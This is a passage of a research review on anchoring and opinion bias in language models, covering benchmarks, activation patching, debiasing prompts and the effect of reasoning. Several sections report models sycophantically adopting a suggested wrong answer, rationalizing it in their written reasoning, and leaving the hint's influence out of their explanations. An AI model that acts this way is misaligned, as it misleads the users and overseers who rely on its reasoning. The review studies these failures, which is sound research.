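Huang and colleagues had already looked inside a model as part of their comparison of 11 models. They call their 100 questions SynAnchors, because DeepSeek-R1 generated most of them from human examples. Human annotators filtered the questions and looked up the answers. They chose facts that models were unlikely to have memorised, such as how much water the world's avocado growers use in a year. The answer is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors were 3.65 billion and 10.85 billion. Some questions required a judgement instead,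 such as a reasonable price for a cinema ticket.

Each model answered every question 100 times per condition, or 30 times for one expensive model. For the higher-or-lower questions, Huang and colleagues calculated the anchoring index. For those with an unrelated number, they calculated the average relative change from the answer without it, and counted a question as anchored if the change exceeded 20% and was statistically significant. These are the results:

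| Model | Index, higher-or-lower | Anchored | Relative change, unrelated number | Anchored | All anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.540 | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 0.623 | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 0.230 | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 0.299 | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 0.332 | 45.0% | 42.4% |
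| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 0.233 | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 0.164 | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.270 | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 0.114 | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 0.112 | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.321 | 33.3% | 0.080 | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The two reasoning models, in the last two rows, are also much larger than most of the others, so the table cannot show how much of their advantage came from reasoning.

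Both measures use absolute values, so a model that moved away from the anchor could also count as anchored. The higher-or-lower anchors were also informative, because they lay between half and twice the true value. A model that knew nothing about avocado farming would often have improved its answer by moving towards them.

To find out where the anchor acts, Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This method changes part of the input and then repairs one internal activation at a time:

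1. In the clean run, the model reads the anchored question, and the researchers store its activations at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to important tokens, including the anchor, which changes the model's answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activation for one token at one layer.

If the answer moves back towards the clean one, the restored activation matters. Huang and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

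recovery = divergence of the corrupted run from the clean run − divergence of the restored run from the clean run

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered in the early layers and hardly at all after the middle of the network. The model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", barely mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and occurs mainly while the model is combining tokens into meanings.

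That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from ten questions and one model. Once attention heads have carried information from the anchor to later positions, restoring the anchor's own activation has little effect. The result may therefore show when the information leaves the anchor, not when it changes the answer. The researchers did not separately track the final position, where the answer forms. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* found the important connections fairly early in Llama, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen.

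Huang and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect in two models. The table gives the share of all questions that remained anchored:

| Strategy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask for careful thought | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Add a relevant background fact | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Ask for a second, more accurate answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tune on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
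| Contrast the final layer with a lower layer | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Contrast the final layer with a higher layer | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| Set independent criteria, then answer | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The two "contrast" strategies adjust the final predictions by comparing them with an earlier layer's predictions. The fine-tuning figures understate any improvement because the questions used for training kept their original results.

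Setting independent criteria reduced the anchored share on the higher-or-lower questions from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. But on questions with an unrelated number, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. The prompt refers to a "given initial reference value", which may have made an unrelated number seem relevant. Background facts may have caused a similar problem, since some contained another number, such as the 27.8 million households in the UK.

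Huang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its written reasoning on questions where the anchor had a weak effect. They suggest that other information dilutes the anchor as the model reasons, but the correlation does not show whether the fewer mentions or the weaker effect came first.

### Attributing the shift to the anchor

Valencia-Clavijo measured the anchor's effect on the models' outputs without examining their internal workings. He divided each prompt into four fields: an opening scene, a higher-or-lower question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. Including or omitting each field gives 16 possible prompts, from the complete text to an empty one. For every answer from 0% to 100%, he calculated how much adding the anchor changed the logarithm of that answer's probability, averaged over the eight combinations of the other three fields.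 This average is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure originally devised for voting power.

The typical model's expected answer was about 7 percentage points higher with the high anchor of 65 than with the low anchor of 10. The Banzhaf values often did not follow this pattern. In GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, the high anchor usually raised the estimate but had a lower average Banzhaf value than the low anchor.

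The anchor still caused the shift, because the number was the only difference between the two prompts. The average Banzhaf value covers all 101 answers, so it reflects whether the anchor makes them more or less probable overall. An anchor can make most answers less probable and still favour the high ones. The change in the expected answer is the better measure of how far an anchor moves a judgement.

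### Whether anchoring is unavoidable

If every token in the context can affect the answer, perhaps no training could prevent anchoring. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, present this as a mathematical theorem. Their argument has five steps:

1. Attention weights are never negative, and at least some are positive.
2. Each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens.
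3. When an anchor comes before a question, attention therefore adds information about the anchor to the model's activation at the question.
4. The answer must then contain some information about the anchor, even if the anchor is irrelevant.
5. Anchoring is therefore unavoidable in any model of this kind.

The first three steps are broadly right for ordinary transformers, though Wu and colleagues accept that the first can fail in models whose attention skips some earlier tokens. The fourth step does not follow, because later layers can cancel or discard what attention has added. A network whose last layer always produced the same answer would satisfy the first two premises, yet nobody could tell from its answer what the anchor was.

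The fifth step also has a gap. Wu and colleagues define anchoring as the estimate rising when the anchor rises. An answer can contain information about the anchor without rising with it, for example if it moves away from the anchor.

Wu and colleagues' estimate of the minimum influence also cannot be right for typical experiments. They multiply 32 layers by an average attention weight of 0.05 and by 2 nats of information per layer, which gives 3.2 nats. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) But an answer cannot contain more information about the anchor than the anchor itself has. If the anchor is high or low with equal probability, the answer can contain at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, about it. Wu and colleagues call 3.2 an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the 0.69-nat limit applies to their own test, which used just two anchors per question.

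That test covered 12 models, all from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 or earlier, and the reported anchoring rates range from 38.4% to 51.2%. The anchor had less effect the later it appeared in an eight-sentence context, as the theory predicts. These results are evidence that those models were anchored, but they cannot establish that every model must be.

In Bose's experiment, anchors had almost no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers about familiar facts, and in Jhang's, random numbers barely moved the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. The anchors may still have caused tiny changes in probability that left the answers the same, but these results show that any unavoidable minimum effect can be too small to matter in practice.

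Wu and colleagues also prove that removing the effects of word order exactly, by averaging over every possible order, takes an impractical number of runs. Eight sentences have 40,320 orders. The anchor appears in all of them, so the proof doesn't show that removing an anchor is impractical.

The argument shows only that the architecture does not guarantee that an irrelevant number will have no influence. How much influence it has depends on training and on what the model already knows.

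### Opinions and the later layers

Most of these experiments used slot-machine numbers, not opinions. The few that traced opinions suggest that they act in later layers. When Wang and colleagues added a user's wrong opinion to a question, the model's preferred answer changed in the late layers. After they replaced the activation at a critical layer with the one from the same question without the opinion, the model agreed with the user less and answered more accurately. The reverse swap made it agree more, which is good evidence that those activations help to cause the agreement.

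Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, did a similar analysis for expert rank. They gave three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters medical questions with wrong hints from people of varying expertise. To track how the answer formed, they converted the activations at intermediate layers into answer probabilities, as if each layer were the last. In a critical late layer, the signal for the correct answer faded, especially when the hint came from someone of higher rank. Joswin and colleagues call this "knowledge erasure", but the knowledge probably remains in the model, since step-by-step reasoning partly restored the correct answer.

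The early-layer effect of numbers and the late-layer effect of opinions may be two stages of the same process. Attention in early layers could carry information about an anchor away from its position, and the preferred answer could then change at the final position in much later layers. Huang and colleagues looked mainly at the first stage, and Joswin and colleagues at the second. Both used a version of Llama-3.1-8B, so one experiment could follow the same anchor through both stages.

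The source of an opinion also seems to have its own effect on a model's activations. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) takes the difference between the average activations for claims with high and low stated authority as a direction that represents authority. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) derives similar directions in four model families, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and changing the activations along them changes the models' behaviour. These results make it less likely that a physician's endorsement influences a model only because it puts an answer in the prompt again, which is how a random word has its effect in contextual entrainment.

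None of these experiments traced an expert's numerical forecast, like the ones that moved GPT-4, through a model. Nor do they explain why different failing scores all lowered GPT-4.1's rating of a creative text by about the same amount. Tracing either effect requires access to a model's activations, which the developers of the leading commercial models do not give to the public. For now, any account of how expert opinions act inside those models is inferred from much smaller models.

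## Why step-by-step reasoning does not remove the effect

Most experiments that trace how an anchor affects a model's internal computation make the model answer immediately. The leading models now usually reason in writing first, so they can consider whether a number is relevant before they answer. This weakens anchoring in some experiments, but in others the answer shifts just as far and the reasoning contains arguments for it.

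### The argument from fast and slow thinking

The expectation that reasoning should help comes from dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Applied to language models, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anchoring is an error of fast thinking.
2. Slow thinking can catch and correct such errors.
3. The reasoning that a model writes before its answer works like slow thinking.
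4. A model that reasons more should therefore show less anchoring.

The first premise has mixed support even in people. The students who had five seconds to estimate a product fit it well, because they had no time to finish the calculation. But Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune still influenced people who were paid for accuracy, and the junior lawyers who threw loaded dice were anchored even though they had a whole case to consider before passing sentence. If the selective-recall account is right, anchoring comes partly from thinking about whether the anchor might be correct, and more of that thinking could make the effect stronger.

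The second premise depends on what information a person has when they think slowly. They can check a quick estimate of 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by finishing the multiplication. But if they doubt Tom's forecast for Ottawa and otherwise know only last week's temperature, they have no calculation to finish. They can trust Tom less, but it is hard to say how much less.

The third premise is only an analogy. A model produces its reasoning one token at a time, using the same layers and attention heads that would have produced an immediate answer, so there is no second system to check the first. The anchor also stays in the context throughout. Training can still teach a model to use its reasoning for checking, and this clearly works in mathematics and programming. It takes experiments to find out whether it also works for anchors.

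### Varying the amount of reasoning

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, published in October 2026, Obada Kraishan tested the conclusion by trying to make the same models reason more or less. The test used 30 short management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing (responding differently to the same options described as gains or losses), loss aversion, escalation of commitment to a failing plan, availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) and confirmation bias.

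Each scenario had a control version and a version with an added feature that should not affect the decision, such as an anchor. The model chose from 7 or 11 numbered options, and Kraishan calculated a score for each scenario:

bias score = (average option with the feature − average option without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The score is positive when the model moved in the direction people typically do. On an 11-option scale, a score of 0.1 means a move of one option. Unlike the anchoring index, the score does not account for how far away the anchor was.

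Kraishan tested seven models from four families, counting Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning available and without it as two models. GPT-5.1 was compared with itself with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 always reason, so Kraishan compared them with their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. The reasoning models ran with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. Kraishan ran every prompt ten times at every setting, for a total of 12,350 calls. The analysis excludes the 1,300 calls in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned despite a limit of 0.

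The limits turned out to have little control over how much the models reasoned. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens per call:

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 reasoned the same amount each time, even when the limit was eight times as high. Comparing results by limit alone would have made it seem that eight times as much reasoning made no difference, so Kraishan used the actual token counts.

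More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Averaged over all six biases and ignoring direction, the reasoning models' bias scores were 0.031 higher than those of their counterparts, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Within each reasoning model, bias did not reliably shrink as the token count rose. Anchoring appeared in all seven models, with an average score of 0.163, or about one and a half options on an 11-option scale. Of the six biases, only anchoring clearly went in the same direction as in humans.

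However, the main comparison is weak evidence about anchoring in particular. The largest average shifts were in loss aversion and framing, where the models moved in the opposite direction from people. If reasoning had halved the average anchoring score and changed nothing else, the pooled figure would have fallen by about 0.014, well within its margin of error of about 0.04. Kraishan also looked for a trend in anchoring alone and found none, but that test had just five scenarios.

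The experiment cannot rule out a moderate benefit from reasoning. The reasoning version of Qwen3 had the lowest anchoring score, 0.11, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning had the highest, 0.20. Those two models differ in much more than reasoning, so the gap between them isn't evidence that reasoning helped. Models still showed anchoring after a few hundred to a few thousand tokens of reasoning, and the experiment did not test longer reasoning.

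Kraishan also added a line telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell in all five scenarios, by an average of 0.015, or about 9% of the effect. The drop was just short of statistical significance (p = .057), and there was no drop in two of the seven models.

The instruction to restate the numbers appeared only in the anchored prompts, not in the control prompts. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that their warning changed GPT-4.1's scores even when there was no earlier score to disregard, so the restating instruction may also have had an effect unrelated to the anchor. Restating the numbers is easy enough to be worth testing again, but the existing evidence does not establish that it works.

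### Buyers who reason

The main evidence on the other side comes from a bargaining experiment. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had one model sell an item to another, using 161 items from an online bargaining dataset. Each side had a target price. In the baseline condition, the researchers gave neither model advice on tactics. In the second, they told the seller to open above its target price. In the third, they also told the buyer that the seller was doing this. They ran each condition 322 times.

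They measured the outcome as the buyer's utility, which is 1 if the buyer pays its target price and 0 at a notional maximum price, 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. In a negotiation over an apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550, which puts the maximum at $2,244:

buyer's utility = ($2,244 − price paid) ÷ ($2,244 − $1,530)

Here a fall of 0.1 in utility costs the buyer about $71. The next table shows how far the high opening price reduced the buyer's utility:

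| Buyer | Baseline utility | Fall, buyer not told | Fall, buyer told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ provides the clearest evidence that reasoning helps. Its developers built it from Qwen2.5, and it lost much less than Qwen2.5 whether or not it was told about the tactic. When it was told, it lost nothing on average to the high opening price. OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o when it was not told, but considerably better when it was. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning mitigates anchoring. Their results support this for QwQ in both conditions, but for o1 only when it was told about the tactic.

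Information about the tactic also helped the models that did not reason, but did not fully protect them. Qwen2.5's loss halved, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. Takenami and colleagues compare this with Palm and Andersson's 2021 study of appraisals, in which people were still susceptible to anchoring even when they knew about it.

A higher price only partly reflects the buyer's anchoring, because the instruction also changed the seller's behaviour, and a seller who opens higher may hold out for more. Reasoning models may bargain harder in general, since o1 and QwQ already had better outcomes in the baseline. The falls in the table are therefore better evidence than individual negotiations. For example, when the seller opened at $2,850 for the apartment and the buyer knew about the tactic, GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and o1 at $1,950, but part of that $450 difference probably reflects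 o1's general advantage as a negotiator.

In 32 of 50 negotiations that the researchers examined, GPT-4o reported being more satisfied as a buyer when the seller opened with a high price than in the baseline, although it paid more. The researchers suggest that it treated getting the seller to come down from a high price as a success, as people sometimes do.

### When reasoning has something to work with

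The experiments may conflict partly because a model can reason its way to an answer without the anchor in some tasks but not in others. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning settings. On factual questions, the reference source had some influence at the low setting and almost none at the high one, perhaps because more reasoning helped the model recall or check the fact. But on choices with no correct answer, an adviser's recommendation had a slightly larger effect at the high setting. Jhang did not test whether these differences were more than chance.

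Bose found that gpt-oss-120B's estimates of invented quantities stayed very close to the anchor, even though it is a reasoning model. Reasoning could not lead it to the true values because invented quantities have none.

Studies of LLM judges point in a similar direction, though less clearly. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* found that reasoning models went along with a false majority on preference questions but had an advantage on factual ones. DeepSeek-R1 typically made its own evaluation first, then revised it to fit the majority's view. But *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with and without reasoning and found that reasoning made them more consistent under every type of bias tested, including majority pressure. In one difficult category, the advantage was 5 to 12 points.

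Even when a check is possible, a model may not carry it out. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much sources influenced several models, with and without reasoning. Sources with mathematically impossible statistics had practically the same influence as sources with valid ones, in every model and in both modes. The models also gave more weight to sources that described a plausible method. On the study's scale of influence, reasoning increased this effect from 0.48 to 0.53 in Claude Sonnet and from 0.11 to 0.24 in a Qwen model, but slightly reduced it in Claude Haiku.

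The effect may also depend on whether a model learned to reason in training or is only prompted to. Lou and Sun's chain-of-thought prompt did not reduce the effect of expert predictions, and the one Kapetanovic and colleagues used increased the effect of an earlier score. Both studies used models that do not reason at length unless prompted. In Huang and colleagues' SynAnchors experiments, the least anchored models had learned to reason in training, though they were also among the largest.

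Some of the disagreement is about measurement. In Yang's experiment on counting grammatical errors, GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower anchoring index than GPT-4o. But on Yang's own sensitivity index, GPT-5.4 scored 1.93 after the low number, while GPT-4o scored only 0.75. This is probably because GPT-5.4 listed far too many errors when given no number, so the low number could pull its count down further. Whether newer models appear less anchored can therefore depend on which index is used.

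*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) shows how many such choices a researcher has. It combines nine models with different prompts, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor, questions and rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 versions of a single anchoring test.

### Reasoning written with the anchor in view

The main explanation for why reasoning fails is that the model has already read the anchor when it starts to reason. It can then look for a route to the expert's answer instead of working out its own. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, provide the most detailed evidence. They asked six models questions with and without a line such as "A Stanford professor suggests [B] may be correct", where the suggested answer was always wrong. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step. The table shows how often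 they abandoned a correct answer for the professor's:

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

In five of the six models, reasoning greatly reduced the professor's influence. The questions had correct answers, many of them in mathematics, so the models could often check. One of the five, o3-mini, is a reasoning model, so it reasons to some extent even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. In the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, reasoning increased the professor's influence. On questions without a correct answer, such as everyday moral dilemmas, all the models were easier to influence, with or without reasoning.

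For the three models whose internals they could access, Feng and colleagues divided each piece of reasoning into ten parts and tracked whether the model's activations favoured its original answer or the suggested one. When the model ended up agreeing with the suggestion, the preference for the suggested answer usually grew as the reasoning went on. This happened even when the model would have resisted the suggestion if it had answered directly.

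Feng and colleagues conclude that the model does not simply settle on agreement when it reads the prompt. But they had sorted the cases by final answer, so every case in the agreeing group was bound to end with a preference for the suggestion. The gradual change in preference is more informative than where it ended. The models already leaned towards the suggestion before writing anything, though less so if the prompt asked for reasoning.

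The written reasoning often supported its conclusion poorly. On questions with correct answers, when the model agreed with the suggested answer, the most common fault was inconsistency. The reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact. On questions of opinion, it tended to list only the advantages of the suggested option. These faults would be expected if the model settled on an answer first and justified it afterwards, but ordinary reasoning contains errors too, so a single faulty argument does not prove that the professor's suggestion caused the fault.

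### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A model's reasoning often doesn't mention that an expert's opinion changed its answer, so a reader may not know to discount that influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this finding to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

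Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. In one hint, a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject endorsed a particular wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 2,034 cases, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the professor's influence as acknowledged in the reasoning in 53.9% of these cases. A second method gave a figure of 97.3%.

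The two methods measured different things. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint, while the second began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. It seems the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not give the professor's opinion as their reason for the answer. This is less serious than concealing the opinion, but it would still mislead a reader who wanted to know why the answer had changed.

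Across all hints, a keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. In both cases, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn that the hint influenced it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. For example, a professor's suggestion might lead a model to examine an option it would otherwise have overlooked and find a genuine argument for it. A model can also mention a hint while comparing answers without having relied on it. Feng and colleagues found that when reasoning led a model away from a wrong suggestion, the text usually did not mention the suggestion.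 The omission of an expert's suggestion is therefore only weak evidence that it influenced the answer, or that it didn't.

A wrong claim can affect a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and Siauw (2026) tested reasoning models that accept images, and scored the reasoning and the answer separately. When users repeatedly pressed a wrong answer to questions about medical images, the most affected model accepted it in its reasoning 95.7% of the time. The claims came from the user, so this is sycophancy rather than anchoring, but it shows that the reasoning may be unsound even when only the conclusion looks suspicious.

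### Reasoning towards a known answer

The most direct measurements of how a visible answer shapes reasoning come from work on training data. Developers sometimes have many questions with good answers but no worked reasoning, so they give a model both the question and the answer and ask it to write the steps in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much the answer steers each step. Their measure uses the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

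trajectory anchoring = average over all tokens of (entropy without the answer − entropy with the answer)

Suppose that at some point in the reasoning, the model's entropy is 2 bits without access to the answer and 1.5 bits with it. The answer has then removed half a bit of uncertainty about what to write next. A high average reduction across the reasoning means that the answer guides the reasoning throughout, even if the text never states it.

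Peng and colleagues also told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The score for word overlap between the reasoning and the answer then fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but the score for trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5 (both scores are on a scale adjusted for comparison). The reasoning therefore depended more on the answer, even though it looked a little more independent. The researchers conjecture that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it, much as people told not to think of a white bear find it hard to think of anything else.

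Training Qwen3-8B on reasoning of this kind also lowered its score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 70.0% to 33.3%. Some of the drop occurred because the training data contained little comparable mathematics. When the model outlined the type of each step before writing the full reasoning, trajectory anchoring decreased and the score fell only to 40.0%. These results suggest that practice in justifying known answers does not prepare a model well to solve problems without being given the answer.

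An expert's opinion may not work in the same way. Peng and colleagues asked the model to explain an answer it had to accept, whereas a model that reads Tom's forecast is free to reject it. To test whether this matters, researchers could have a model reason about Ottawa's temperature without seeing Tom's guess, then insert that reasoning into a prompt that includes the guess and ask only for the final forecast. If the forecast stayed near 68°F, Tom's influence would normally have to pass through the reasoning. If it still moved towards 60°F, the guess would be affecting the answer directly, and even independent reasoning would not be enough to prevent this.

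## Why telling a model to ignore an opinion falls short

Telling a model to disregard an opinion in its prompt, like asking it to reason, doesn't reliably protect it from that opinion. Lou and Sun's ignore prompt did not reduce the average effect of expert predictions, and the warning that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested helped on one task but not on another. Part of the problem is that "ignore this" can mean several things.

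### What "ignore it" asks for

Suppose a user tells the model that Tom guessed 60°F for Ottawa and asks it to ignore his guess. The model could leave Tom out of its answer, give his guess less weight, or give the forecast it would have given if the guess had never been in the prompt.

Leaving Tom out of the model's explanation does not change its forecast. Giving his guess less weight reduces the shift but does not remove it. If the model's own forecast is 68°F and the weight of the guess falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the answer rises from 61.6°F to 64.8°F, which is still 3.2 degrees below the 68°F it would give without anchoring.

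To give that forecast, the model has to work out its own answer to a prompt it has not received. This is easy if it can recall or calculate the answer, since Tom's guess then plays no part. Otherwise the model has to estimate how far the guess has moved it and move back by the same amount:

corrected forecast = forecast without the guess + actual shift − estimated shift

Suppose Tom's guess has moved the forecast down by 6 degrees, from 68°F to 62°F. A model that estimates the shift at 2 degrees corrects too little, to 64°F, and one that estimates it at 10 degrees corrects too much, to 72°F. If both models make the same errors after Sally's guess of 76°F, the anchoring index is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. A model that corrects too little on half of its questions and too much on the other half has an average index of 0, even though every forecast is 4 degrees off.

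### Warned participants and instructed jurors

People find this correction hard too. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson and colleagues (1996) found that participants had difficulty avoiding anchoring even after being warned about it. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found that rewarding people for accuracy moved their estimates further from an anchor when they knew which way to adjust, but not when they were unsure.

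Judges give a similar instruction when they tell jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Steblay and colleagues found that such evidence still influenced verdicts after the instruction, though jurors seemed to comply better when the judge explained the ruling.

The closest parallel is hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites studies in which this bias persisted even when people were explicitly told to overcome it or given incentives to pretend they didn't know the outcome.

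### Instructions compared with real ignorance

Researchers can easily run a model on a prompt that leaves out an opinion, but they can't make a person forget one. Christian and Mazor used this method with race and gender. They checked whether GPT-4.1 and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could be given these details and still reproduce the decisions the models made without them. They took 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts mentioned neither.

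Each decision was measured as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". The table shows how far, on average, the answers were from the blind ones, in either direction. A distance of 1.34 means the odds differ by a factor of about four.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
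| Answer from a redacted copy, with the original still in the context | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from the ones it gave without seeing the opinion. The instruction that asked directly for the decision the model would have made without the opinion moved them furthest. Adding a copy of the case without the opinion didn't help while the original was still in the context.

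The same instructions partly reduced the average differences between demographic groups, and with the redacted copy those differences were no longer statistically detectable. Both results are possible because the instructions often changed how likely a model was to answer "yes", whatever the person's group. A company that checked only for equal treatment of groups could approve a prompt that had changed many individual decisions.

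Some of the distance may have nothing to do with race or gender. The blind prompts apparently contained no ignore instruction, so the wording itself may have changed the answers, as it may have with Kapetanovic and colleagues' warning. Adding the same instruction to the blind prompts would show how much of the distance remains.

Individual cases show over-correction more clearly. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 on the log-odds scale. When asked what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, it disfavoured them by 1.95.

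A second experiment more closely resembled a prompt that contains an opinion. Christian and Mazor wrote up 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing dishes, with a full account from each side. The only differences between versions of a dispute were the order of the accounts and which one the user called "my side". Calling a position the user's own raised Qwen's support for it by 16.10 on the log-odds scale and GPT-4.1's by 9.34.

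The instruction "Ignore the fact that one of these parties happens to be me" did not eliminate the shift toward the user. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 under every instruction tested. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most of them, but asking it not to be sycophantic produced a shift of 5.94 against the user.

The models did much better with access to their actual blind answers. Christian and Mazor gave them a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%, though some of their requests still revealed the person's gender through pronouns. They then gave each model its blind answers to properly redacted prompts. Both models mostly adopted these answers, and their decisions came closer to the blind ones than with no instruction.

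In the disputes, GPT-4.1 adopted the blind answer in 79% of cases (83% when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But a model that averaged the blind answer with its own biased one would produce the same pattern, so the seven-point gap doesn't establish intent.

### Setting a known outcome aside

More recent models can do surprisingly well at this. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang tested hindsight bias with 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate calls, Jhang revealed an outcome and asked for the estimate the model would have made without knowing it. Half of these prompts also told the model to set the outcome aside and predict "from the situation alone".

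These are the average changes from the original forecast, in percentage points:

| Model | Without the ignore instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +46.0 | −2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.8 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning setting | +9.0 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning setting | −3.1 | −4.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +49.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +46.4 | −7.8 |

(The middle column is the sum of two differences that Jhang published.)

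For GPT-6.1 Sol and gpt-oss-120b, the instruction removed nearly all of a very large average shift, but it may have done so by clarifying the question. When a prompt revealed an outcome and repeated the original question, GPT-6.1 Sol always answered 100%, which is sensible for something that has already happened. It may have treated the retrospective question the same way when the ignore instruction was absent. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini on its high setting hardly raised their estimates even without the instruction, so there was little to correct.

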